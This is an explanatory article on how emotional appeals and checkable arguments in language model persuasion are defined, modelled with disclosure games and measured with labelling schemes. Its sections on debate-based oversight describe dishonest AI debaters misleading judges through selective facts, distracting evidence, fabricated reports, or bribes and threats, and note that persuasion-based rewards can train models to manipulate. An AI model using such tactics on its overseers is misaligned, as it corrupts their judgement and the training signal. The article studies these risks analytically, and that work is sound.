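# Emotional Appeals and Checkable Arguments in Language Model Persuasion: How They Are Measured and What They Reveal

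## What counts as an emotional appeal and what counts as a checkable argument

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, feel or do with a message. Scholars have studied it since antiquity, first as the craft of speaking in courts and assemblies and much later as a branch of experimental psychology. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a persuasive message on almost any topic and continue the argument when the reader replies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys early experiments on vaccination, politics, advertising and charitable giving.

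Like people, language models persuade both by citing figures and giving reasons and by appealing to fear, pity, hope or loyalty. Researchers want to know how often models do each, which changes more minds, and whether a capable model's use of emotional appeals is a sign that it lacks good arguments. To answer these questions, they first need a way to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart, and the everyday contrast between "emotional" and "logical" does this poorly.

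An emotional appeal is an attempt to evoke an emotion in an audience as support for a claim. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) gives a similar definition and counts appeals to fear, pity, anger, hope, pride, guilt and loyalty. "The residents are frightened" is not necessarily an emotional appeal, because it reports an emotion but may not evoke one. A horror film that evokes fear without using it to support a claim is not an emotional appeal.

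A claim is checkable if it is specific enough that someone with the relevant sources could find it true or false. An argument offers one or more premises (reasons) for a conclusion. It is checkable if its factual premises are checkable claims and a reader can inspect the step from them to the conclusion. The conclusion itself may be a recommendation that no source could settle.

### Logos, pathos and ethos

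Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle distinguished three ways a speech can persuade. It can make the speaker seem worthy of belief (ethos), put the hearers into a certain frame of mind (pathos), or prove something (logos). His distinction between logos and pathos does not match the distinction between what can and cannot be checked.

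Aristotle's logos covers "proof, or apparent proof", so it includes arguments that only look valid as well as sound ones. Its premises don't have to be established facts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains that the speaker reasons from opinions the audience already holds, and that the typical rhetorical argument, the enthymeme, often leaves a premise for the hearers to fill in. In Aristotle's example, a speaker can show that Dorieus won a crown just by saying that he won at the Olympic games, since everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. The omission is harmless in this case, but people are unlikely to check a premise that nobody states. Witnesses and written contracts, which a modern fact-checker would ask for first, fall outside all three modes because Aristotle treated them as ready-made materials that a speaker only has to use.

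Pathos relies partly on claims about what happened. Aristotle defined anger as a painful desire for revenge after an undeserved slight. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, a speaker who wants to make an audience angry must therefore convince it that there was a slight, that a particular person committed it, and that the person had no right to. At least the first two claims can often be checked.

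Aristotle seems divided about emotion in the *Rhetoric*. Early on, he compares moving a judge to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but a chapter later he accepts emotion as one of the three proper means of persuasion. Scholars have argued for more than a century over whether the chapters conflict. In one reconciliation, which the encyclopedia credits to Christof Rapp, Aristotle objected chiefly to stock emotional appeals that had nothing to do with the case, and to teachers who taught these and neglected argument. On that reading, his complaint was mostly about relevance, which is separate from both emotion and checkability.

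### One claim, four versions

The following example is invented, including its figures. A speaker wants a town to close an old footbridge.

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotional** | "On 3 March a plank gave way under a nine-year-old girl. She hung over the river by her arms until her brother dragged her back. The county engineer had found rot in 14 of the 40 deck supports a month earlier. Next time there may be no brother. Close it." | "Picture your own child halfway across. Could you ever forgive yourself for having kept quiet? Close it, before it breaks all our hearts." |
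| **Neutral** | "The county engineer's February report found rot in 14 of the 40 deck supports. County rules require closure when more than a quarter have rotted. Fourteen of 40 is 35 per cent. The bridge should close." | "Sound infrastructure policy balances access against risk. Where a holistic assessment tilts towards risk, precaution is the rational course. The bridge should therefore close." |

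Many readers would find the top-left passage the most emotional in the table, but it is also full of specific details. A reporter could ask for the engineer's findings, look for the girl's family, and inspect the plank. Without its last two sentences, the passage would still contain most of its support for closing the bridge. The bottom-right passage sounds like reasoning, and even uses the word "therefore", but it gives a sceptic nothing to look up because it leaves out who made the assessment and what they found.

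Automatic tools that score the style of a text can run into this problem. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer with 15 dimensions grouped under logos, ethos and pathos. They illustrate the need for it with two messages against plastic pollution that reach the same conclusion, one using statistics and institutional sources, the other using urgency and threat. The scorer counts connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" towards logos, so the bottom-right passage would earn some credit for its last sentence. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe how reasoning is presented and do not establish that a claim is true or an inference valid.

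### Checkable, true, relevant, persuasive

Four properties of a claim are easy to run together, and the footbridge can keep them apart.

"Rot in 14 of the 40 deck supports" is checkable because the figure is supposed to come from an engineer's report, and anyone who has the report can look it up. If the engineer found rot in only four supports, the claim is false but still checkable. A precise figure that a model invents is checkable too. Counting such claims therefore measures how much of what a speaker says can be checked, but someone must still check the claims to learn whether they are true.

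A claim is relevant if it bears on the conclusion. The claim that the bridge's builder later went to prison for tax fraud could be checkable and true, but it would be almost no evidence about whether the supports hold today. Relevance can also depend on a second premise. Without the county's rule about a quarter of the supports, a listener has little idea whether 14 rotten ones out of 40 is alarming or ordinary for a bridge of that age. The same test applies to emotional material. The girl's fall bears on the danger, and fear may be a fitting response to it, though a separate literature addresses when emotional appeals are justified.

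Persuasiveness is an effect on an audience. Researchers usually measure it as belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief between the start and the end of the persuasion attempt. Any of the four passages might win a vote at a town meeting, but the result would not be evidence of the wood's condition.

Uncheckable statements can still be legitimate. "A child's safety matters more than a ten-minute detour" is a value judgement that no archive could confirm, but the case for closing the bridge probably needs something like it. Such statements become a problem when they take the place of needed facts about the bridge's supports.

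### How audiences process a message

Psychologists' best-known explanation for why an audience might accept the bottom-right passage is the elaboration likelihood model, set out by Petty and Cacioppo (1986) in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the information that bears on an issue. According to the model, people want to hold correct attitudes but differ in how willing and able they are to do this thinking. When motivation and ability are both high, they weigh the arguments, which is the central route to persuasion. When either is low, they rely more on cues that take less effort, such as an attractive or expert source, a pleasant feeling, or the number of arguments, which is the peripheral route. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and the model predicts that attitudes formed near the central end last longer, resist counterarguments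 better and predict behaviour better.

Emotion can persuade through both the central and the peripheral route, so the two routes do not correspond to "logical" and "emotional" appeals. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, review several ways this can happen. When people think little about a message, emotion works as a simple cue, so a good mood makes them like whatever accompanies it. When they think carefully, they may treat the feeling as evidence and assess whether it is a good reason for their judgement, or the feeling may bias the thoughts that come to mind. In a 1993 experiment, participants saw an advertisement for a pen during either a humorous or a neutral television programme. Some expected to choose a free pen afterwards, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement, while others expected to choose coffee. The humorous programme made both groups like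 the pen more. It did so by prompting more favourable thoughts about the pen in the group expecting a pen, and without changing thoughts in the other group. Petty and Briñol write that fear tends to persuade poorly as a simple cue, because it is unpleasant, but works better when people think through how severe the threat is and whether the recommended action would avert it.

Careful thinking doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Petty and Cacioppo compare someone using the central route to a diligent student in an exam, who is more likely to answer correctly than one who guesses from the position of the options, but can still get it wrong. They also define a "strong" argument by its effect, as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it. One of their strong arguments for a compulsory final exam at universities is that grades at Duke University rose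 by 31 per cent after one was introduced, against 8 per cent at comparable schools. A student reading that has no way of knowing whether it happened, and Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters can construct strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information".

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) tested the exam arguments against an independent standard. Two analysts put a fixed set of critical questions to nine strong and nine weak arguments, such as whether another explanation was plausible. The strong arguments came out better, because the consequences promised by the weak ones were less desirable and the exam was less likely to bring them about. Yet when Areni and Lutz had asked ordinary participants to rate the same material in 1988, the participants registered only the difference in desirability and missed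 that the evidence for the promised benefits was thin. This is one study on one topic, but it suggests that readers who are doing their best can still overlook flaws that checking would expose.

The model has held up reasonably well. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, but notes that critics still doubt whether the two routes are distinct processes. The definition of a strong argument somewhat weakens the support for that prediction. As the argumentation scholar Daniel O'Keefe pointed out, it is almost true by definition that strong arguments persuade attentive people better.

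### Language models, rewards and judges

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so at that stage it continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called post-training. In a common form of post-training, the model writes many answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from people, from a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs.

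Where nobody can write an automatic test, the people responsible for a model (its overseers) often have to judge answers that they could not have produced and may not fully understand. One proposed method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Suppose a town councillor with no training in engineering has to judge whether the footbridge is safe. The councillor cannot inspect 40 supports, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the dispute may narrow to a single support and a single line of the report, which a layperson can look at. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which only one model argues, the experimenter assigns it an answer that may be wrong, and no opponent points out what it left out.

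These methods depend on what the judge responds to. If the councillor responds to persuasive force, the debater with the better story about the river can win with the wrong answer. When the verdict also serves as the reward, the harm extends to the model's later answers, because training makes whatever persuaded the councillor more common in them, whether that was a page reference, a story about a frightened child or a confident "therefore".

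The elaboration likelihood model gives some reason to expect judges in these settings to rely on cues over arguments, because they often know little about the subject. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* describes jurors doing the same when they cannot understand the content, face heavy jargon or have no personal stake. Petty and Cacioppo also thought it unsurprising that persuaders favour the peripheral route, which relies on cues, "when the only available arguments are weak", or when the audience is unlikely to think hard. An emotional passage could just as well come from a model with good arguments that has learned from earlier judges that few of them read closely, so an overseer can't safely treat it as a sign of weak arguments.

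## When an emotional appeal would reveal a weak case: the theory

Many people suspect that a speaker who appeals to emotion lacks good evidence. A speaker who had good evidence would show it because it helps the case, so an audience that gets a frightening story instead can infer that the speaker had nothing better. Economists have studied this inference since around 1980, mostly to explain what sellers tell buyers about quality. They use disclosure games, in which an informed speaker chooses what to reveal and an audience then decides what to believe. In these games, the inference is valid only under demanding assumptions.

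An emotional appeal without evidence counts as silence in a disclosure game. So does any other message that gives the audience no facts, including the dry passage about "sound infrastructure policy" in the footbridge example. The games are about missing evidence, so emotion matters in them only when a speaker uses it in place of evidence.

### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so may as well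 state the number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

The same thing happens with evidence. Suppose a speaker's evidence comes in five equally common levels, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), and the speaker wants the audience to believe the level is as high as possible. At the start, no speaker shows any evidence.

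| Speakers who stay silent | Average level among them | Speakers who would do better to show their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 5 | 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 2 | Level 3 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Level 2 |
| Level 1 | 1 | None |

If an audience knows which levels of speaker stay silent, it will assume that a silent speaker is at the average of those levels. At first the average is 3, which underrates speakers at levels 4 and 5, so they show their evidence. The average then falls to 2, so speakers at level 3 show theirs. It falls again to 1.5, and speakers at level 2 do the same. Economists call this process unravelling. At the end, only speakers at level 1 stay silent, and the audience knows their level whether or not they show evidence.

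An audience that reasoned this way would treat every emotional appeal without evidence as an admission of the worst possible case. Few people would reason so strictly, and the games produce this result by assuming that the speaker certainly has evidence, cannot lie about it and can show it without spending money or effort. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his game can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

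Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman has. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by changing alone), the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. If the salesman reports fewer facts than the buyer can take in, the buyer assumes the worst about the missing ones. A councillor who will listen to only three facts about the footbridge should therefore expect the three most favourable out of perhaps forty, rather than a representative sample. A speaker who offers one fact and uses the remaining time for an emotional appeal looks worse than one who offers three.

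### When the speaker may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why company managers often withhold information even when releasing it would cost the company nothing. According to Smith's summary in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass as uninformed.

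A language model can also be uninformed, since it may have searched and found nothing or had no means of searching. To see how much this matters, suppose the strength of a case ranges from 0 (the evidence is entirely against it) to 1 (entirely for it), with every value equally likely. With probability p, the speaker has evidence that reveals the exact strength. Otherwise, the speaker has no evidence and knows no more than the audience.

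Call the audience's belief after silence x. A speaker whose evidence reveals a strength above x gains by showing it, and a speaker whose evidence reveals less than x gains by keeping quiet. The audience therefore hears silence from two groups:

- Speakers without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all speakers, and the average strength of their cases is 1/2.
- Speakers who are hiding evidence make up a share px, and the average strength of their cases is x/2.

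A rational audience's belief must equal the average over both groups:

x = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives

px²/2 + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

Smith derives the general version of this equation and proves that it has exactly one solution, which always lies below the average strength. Silence is therefore still evidence of a weaker case than average, but no longer of the weakest possible case.

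| Chance that the speaker holds evidence (p) | Belief after silence (x) | Share of silent speakers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

When the probability p that the speaker has evidence is 0.5, silence lowers the audience's belief only from 0.5 to 0.41, because most silent speakers have no evidence. At p = 0.9, silence lowers the belief to 0.24, and most silent speakers are hiding evidence.

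A model that has read widely and can search the county's records would very likely have found the engineer's report, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why it didn't cite the report. This is probably the best theoretical reason to read more into an emotional appeal from a capable model than into the same appeal from a passer-by.

But p is the chance that a particular speaker has evidence on a particular question. If no engineer has inspected the footbridge, p is close to zero even for the most capable model. The audience also needs a rough idea of p, which it may not have for a model whose training data and tools it cannot see. Finally, the calculation changes p while holding everything else fixed, whereas a more capable model is also likely to be better at inventing a report or writing a moving story, and both undermine the inference.

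### What breaks the inference

Fabrication does the most damage to this inference. Grossman could set lies aside because his sellers can guarantee what they say, and buyers disregard any claim without a guarantee. Milgrom relied on product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws to rule out lies. A language model can make up an inspection report in a second, and a reader who can't look it up can't tell it from a real one. Speakers with weak cases then have no need to stay silent. The inference could even reverse, because if the unscrupulous speakers all cite invented figures, the ones who still make a bare emotional appeal may be those who refused to invent anything. How often models fabricate when training rewards persuasion is an empirical question. The closest substitute for Grossman's guarantee is probably a page reference that the reader checks.

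The audience also has to notice that evidence is missing and draw the right conclusion, and many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple disclosure game. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they played repeatedly and received feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so withholding was often a sensible choice. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, gives the example of restaurants. They usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them to, although in theory all but the worst should have been eager to.

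Showing evidence can also take a lot of time, so a speaker with a strong case may instead make a quick claim that can't be checked. Grossman's example is a doctor who has made a real contribution to the study of ulcers. Explaining it might take four years of medical training, so the doctor may be tempted to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead.

Suppose that every speaker has evidence and that showing it reduces the speaker's payoff by a fixed amount c, measured on the same scale as strength. A speaker at the dividing line T gets T − c from showing evidence and T/2, the average strength of everyone below the line, from staying silent. That speaker is indifferent between the two, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, every speaker below 0.2 stays silent, and if c is 0.2, every speaker below 0.4 does.

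The same arithmetic applies to audiences that respond to emotion for its own sake. Suppose a short message has room for either evidence or a moving story, and the story raises the audience's belief by 0.2 whatever the facts are. A speaker who presents evidence gives up that 0.2, so speakers with cases as strong as 0.39 will tell the story. If the message has room for both, every speaker adds the story, and the audience learns nothing from its presence.

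An overseer usually can't tell which of these obstacles lies behind an emotional appeal. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine such obstacles in one game where only the speaker knows the cost of disclosure. Dye's uninformed manager becomes the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. They also show that full disclosure is possible even when the cost is always positive, contrary to common belief. If disastrous values are common enough, silence looks so alarming that speakers disclose despite the cost. When they applied the game to managers' earnings forecasts, they found a substantial amount of voluntarily disclosed bad news, which the classic games without random costs rule out. Real speakers are apparently more forthcoming than the simple theory predicts, at least in a setting where investors can later compare the forecast with the result.

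Unravelling cannot start when the question is one of value. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions for unravelling, including that quality lies on a single well-defined scale and that all buyers are alike. There is no such scale for deciding whether a town should spend its money on the footbridge or the library. Residents who agree on every fact may still disagree about which facts favour the bridge, so there is no "best evidence" for the strongest speaker to show first. An appeal to pity or loyalty may be a reasonable part of the case, and an audience would be wrong to treat it as a sign that something is missing.

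Even on factual questions, evidence is often too coarse to reveal exactly how strong a case is. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that games with coarse or partial evidence typically have many equilibria, which differ in how the audience interprets messages that nobody sends. In such games, the theory no longer implies a single interpretation of silence.

Finally, some speakers add emotion to good evidence, as in the footbridge passage about the girl's fall. In a disclosure game, that passage counts as showing evidence, so the inference doesn't apply to it. Anyone testing the suspicion about emotional appeals should therefore record whether each one came with checkable evidence. A count of emotional appeals alone would group this passage with "Close it, before it breaks all our hearts."

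### How much one appeal should change a belief

Since so many things can weaken the inference, it is more useful to ask how strong it is than whether it holds. The answer depends on two rates: how often a speaker makes an emotional appeal when the case is weak, and how often the same speaker makes one when the case is strong. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says that

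odds of a weak case after the appeal = odds before the appeal × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a hypothetical model makes emotional appeals in 30% of its weak cases and 20% of its strong ones. An appeal is then 1.5 times as likely in a weak case as in a strong one, so an overseer who began with even odds should move to 1.5:1 after seeing one, which is a 60% chance that the case is weak. The appeal is evidence of a weak case, but if the overseer rejected every answer containing one, about 40% of the rejected answers would have strong cases. If only one in ten of the model's cases is weak, an appeal raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the chance of a weak case from 10% to about 14%.

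The rate of emotional appeals in strong cases matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose a model makes emotional appeals in every weak case and in 20% of strong ones. Appeals are then only five times as common in weak cases, so if weak and strong cases are equally likely at the outset, seeing an appeal raises the probability that the case is weak from 50% to 83%. Raising it to 95% would require appeals to be 19 times as common in weak cases. We therefore can't tell what an appeal reveals from a study that measures only how often models use emotion when defending wrong answers, because we also need to know how often they use it when defending right ones.

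In the Dye calculation, suppose a case is weak if its strength is below 0.5, and that weak and strong cases are equally likely. When p is 0.5, speakers stay silent in 91% of weak cases and 50% of strong ones, so silence raises the probability that a case is weak from 50% to 65%. When p is 0.9, the rates are 53% and 10%, and silence raises that probability to 84%. The ratio between the second pair of rates is large because speakers with strong cases in the game stay silent only when they have nothing to show. A real model might make emotional appeals in strong cases out of habit or because the user seemed upset, which would lower the ratio. How often real models do this has to be measured.

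Several emotional appeals in one conversation are not independent evidence of a weak case. If a model tends to write emotionally about children, its third mention of a frightened child adds very little evidence to the first.

### What an opponent changes

So far, the audience has had to guess at evidence it cannot see, but an opponent may be able to produce that evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the issue and the parties' motives may not need competition, because scepticism alone can be enough. Competition is not generally sufficient for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but if the parties' interests are opposed strongly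 enough, it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

Adding an opponent to the worked example shows how. The opponent also holds the evidence with probability p, but wants the audience to believe the lowest possible figure. The speaker now shows any evidence above 0.5, and the opponent shows any evidence below it. The audience sees nothing only when the side that would benefit lacks the evidence, which happens with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.9, that is 10% of the time, compared with 32% when the speaker is alone. When neither side shows anything, the missing evidence is equally likely to have favoured either of them, so a sceptical listener's belief should stay at 0.5, as a naive listener's would. Neither listener has to work out what an emotional appeal implies about hidden evidence.

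This all depends on the two sides wanting opposite things. Two contractors competing to replace the footbridge would each expose the other's shoddy work, but neither would mention that a cheap repair might be enough, because both want the bridge replaced.

Debate between language models satisfies the condition by design, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked when this is enough for the true answer to win. In their simplified version, called feature debate, the world is a long list of facts and the correct answer depends on some of them. Each debater proposes an answer, then they take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has revealed N. The judge updates correctly on every fact but doesn't consider why the debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.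 Kovařík and Carey leave out lies, reasoning that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and penalise it.

The true answer provably wins under optimal play if the question depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the question depends on even one more fact, this is no longer guaranteed. The worst-case error is then the maximum possible, and for some questions the average error is half that.

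Suppose that the footbridge is safe only if all 40 of its supports are sound, that all 40 are, and that each debater may speak 39 times. The honest debater has to leave out one support, and the dishonest debater will talk about anything except that support. A judge who began by expecting rot may end the debate almost certain that the bridge is dangerous. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They also describe distracting evidence, a misleading point that takes one turn to make and several to answer. A dishonest debater can keep raising such points until the judge's patience runs out. A true story about another bridge collapsing might work this way if the honest debater needs three turns to explain why that bridge was different.

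Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence for one side or the other. The judge can then add up the strengths of the facts, measured in log-odds, and each debater's best strategy is to present the strongest ones. But a short debate can still mislead the judge. Suppose the true answer has five supporting facts worth 1 point each, and the false answer has two worth 2 points each. The false answer wins 4 to 2 if each side gets two turns, but the true answer wins 5 to 4 if each side gets five.

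In the longer debate, the side with two facts has nothing useful to say in its last three turns. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters in this position fall back on irrelevant arguments. If emotion doesn't sway the judge, an emotional appeal is an irrelevant argument, and a debater would make it only after running out of favourable facts. The suspicion that an emotional appeal reveals a weak case seems better justified here, because every appeal uses up a turn that could have gone to evidence. It still doesn't follow that the debater is wrong, because a debater with a single decisive fact runs out of material after one turn.

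Kovařík and Carey also suggest a simple way to check whether a debate is working. In their game, the last speaker has an advantage when the judge still lacks important facts, so if swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth. An overseer can run this check without knowing the right answer.

None of these proofs covers a judge who responds to emotion, because the debaters in feature debate can only state facts. Kovařík and Carey list biased judges and manipulation among the obstacles for realistic debates. They mention that a debater might try to bribe or threaten the judge, and that a threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

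## Labelling persuasion techniques and counting checkable claims

To find out whether emotional appeals are more common in weak cases, researchers have to count the appeals in weak and strong cases and note whether each came with checkable evidence. Models write far more text than people can label by hand, so researchers usually give most of the counting to another model. One kind of tool, a technique labeller, names the persuasion techniques in a passage, such as a logical appeal or an appeal to fear. Another, a claim counter, picks out the statements that someone could check, and sometimes checks them. Readers can easily confuse the two results, because they may assume that a passage labelled "logical appeal" is full of facts.

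### Where the lists put emotion and evidence

A labeller needs a list of techniques, and the existing lists come from research communities with different interests. According to Gong and colleagues' review of the field, researchers studying charity appeals and crowdfunding focused on social strategies, those studying argumentation focused on logical structure, and those studying propaganda catalogued its techniques.

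In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues published the first large benchmark for finding propaganda in English news articles, using a list of 18 techniques. The SemEval workshops, where research teams compete on the same labelled data, later extended the work to memes and other languages. Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* and apply the list to 1,266 Indian articles about two political disputes. They added "assertion", which means stating something as fact without support, and "glittering generalities", which are vague words with pleasant associations.

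The propaganda list has a label for appeals to emotion, fear and prejudice, and several others that often involve emotion, such as loaded language and flag-waving, but none for giving evidence. The closest is "appeal to authority", which Afroz and colleagues group under manipulation through popularity. The omission is reasonable for a list of propaganda techniques, but it prevents a labeller from recording, for example, that a frightening passage came with an engineer's report.

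By 2023, the SemEval scheme had grown to 23 techniques under six strategies: attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call, and manipulative wording. None of the strategies is named after emotion. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore record emotion separately in *ExTax*, a system for detecting disinformation, with labels for fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness. Separate labels suit the question about weak cases better, because one passage can count as both a justification and an appeal to fear. But Luo and colleagues treat all five emotions as forms of manipulation, so their scheme cannot label an emotional appeal as justified.

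Zeng and colleagues published a longer list in 2024, while studying how persuasion can make language models break their safety rules. It has 40 techniques in 15 families, ranging from encouragement and framing to threats. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra used it in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) to audit the everyday advice that models give. The list has separate labels for positive and negative emotional appeals, and for "evidence-based persuasion" and "logical appeal". The labelling instructions illustrate evidence-based persuasion with statistics about deaths from smoking, and logical appeal with a step-by-step explanation of why nicotine patches work. A passage can therefore count as a logical appeal because of how it explains something, even if it offers no evidence.

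The Persuasion Index, the automatic scorer from Gong and colleagues, places "evidence" under logos and "sentiment" under pathos. It detects evidence by searching for numbers, units, names, web links and phrases such as "studies show". Its list of units includes "million", so "there are a million reasons to close this bridge" would count towards statistical evidence. "Nobody has inspected the east side" would not, although the council's records could confirm or refute it. The phrase "according to" counts as evidence under logos, as authority under ethos and as a propaganda cue under pathos. Words for danger and loss also count towards pathos, even in an accident report. The separate scores for evidence and sentiment are therefore more useful here than the totals for logos and pathos.

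| List | Emotion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda list (18 techniques) | One label for emotion, fear and prejudice, plus related labels such as loaded language | No label |
| SemEval-2023 scheme (23 techniques, six strategies) | No strategy of its own | No strategy of its own |
| Zeng's list (40 techniques) | Separate labels for positive and negative emotional appeals | "Evidence-based persuasion", separate from "logical appeal" |
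| Persuasion Index (15 dimensions) | "Sentiment", under pathos | "Evidence", under logos |

### From guidelines to labels

Afroz and colleagues followed a fairly standard procedure. They wrote a manual with definitions and examples, then trained nine labellers on it. The labellers marked a trial set of articles independently, met to discuss their disagreements, and repeated this until their labelling stabilised before they labelled the main collection.

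Annotator agreement was measured with a version of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.611 for whether an article favoured the government, the opposition or neither, but only 0.312 for persuasion techniques. When two annotators labelled the same article, on average only 36% of the techniques marked by at least one of them were marked by both. The annotators were trained and worked from the same manual, so much of the difficulty probably lies in the categories themselves.

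Poungpeth and colleagues needed labels for several thousand model replies, so they had a model do most of the labelling. Two experts first labelled 53 replies, and the team used those labels to compare 18 set-ups. These covered three inexpensive models, each with two versions of the instructions and three randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. For each technique it found, it had to quote the relevant words and briefly justify the label, which lets a person check the label against the text.

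Poungpeth and colleagues let the labeller name at most three techniques per reply because, in early tests, one model found more techniques than the experts did and another found fewer. This limit probably leaves some emotional appeals uncounted. If a reply contains three long explanations and one sentence meant to frighten the reader, the frightening sentence is the most likely to go unlabelled. The percentages are therefore best read as how often a technique was among the three most prominent in a reply.

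### Why rare labels have low kappas

For the 53 replies, Poungpeth and colleagues report two kappas that seem to conflict. The macro-averaged kappa, which gives every technique equal weight, is 0.597. The micro-averaged kappa, which usually means pooling all the yes-or-no decisions before calculating, is 0.847. The formula helps to explain the gap:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

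Suppose two people label 100 replies for a common persuasion technique and a rare one, and each person applies the label in half of their disagreements.

| | Both apply it | Only one applies it | Neither applies it | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 65 | 10 | 25 | 90% | 0.76 |
| Appeal to guilt | 1 | 4 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 |
| Both pooled | 66 | 14 | 120 | 93% | 0.85 |

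The labellers agree more often about guilt, but the kappa for guilt is much lower. Each of them applies the guilt label to only three replies in 100, so they would agree about 94% of the time if they assigned it at random at that rate. Their observed agreement of 96% is only slightly higher. Both labellers marked only one of the five replies that at least one of them marked.

The macro average of the two kappas is 0.54. The pooled kappa is 0.85, higher than either technique's own, because it also counts the labellers' agreement that logical appeals are common and appeals to guilt are rare, which is obvious from skimming the replies. A list with a few common techniques and dozens of rare ones will tend to produce the same pattern.

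Small samples make the problem worse. If one expert applies a label to a single reply out of 53 and the other never applies it, they agree on 52 replies but the kappa is zero. Some of the low kappas behind the 0.597 may therefore come from too few examples rather than real confusion. The description of the procedure also suggests that the experts discussed their disagreements before the kappas were calculated. If so, both figures overstate how well they would agree working alone. Neither average gives the reliability of any single label, such as "negative emotional appeal". Measuring that would require a separate kappa for the label and a sample with enough examples of it.

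Classifiers are also hard to test on rare labels. "Reductio ad Hitlerum", which means discrediting an idea by linking it to a hated group, appears 17 times in Afroz and colleagues' collection, and only four of those examples are in the test data. Missing one of them lowers the measured detection rate by 25 percentage points.

### How accurate automatic labels are

The set-up that Poungpeth and colleagues chose scored 98.1% on accuracy@3 and 58.3% on precision@3. Accuracy@3 usually means the share of replies in which at least one of the model's labels matched the experts', which fits here because 98.1% corresponds to 52 of the 53 replies. This is an easy test when one technique, the logical appeal, appears in most replies. Precision@3 is normally the share of the model's labels that were correct, so about four in ten were wrong, even though the team accepted any label that either expert had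 used. The true share of wrong labels may be smaller if the score also dropped when the model named fewer than three techniques. However, the team seems to have picked the best of its 18 set-ups using the same 53 replies, so performance on new text is likely to be somewhat worse.

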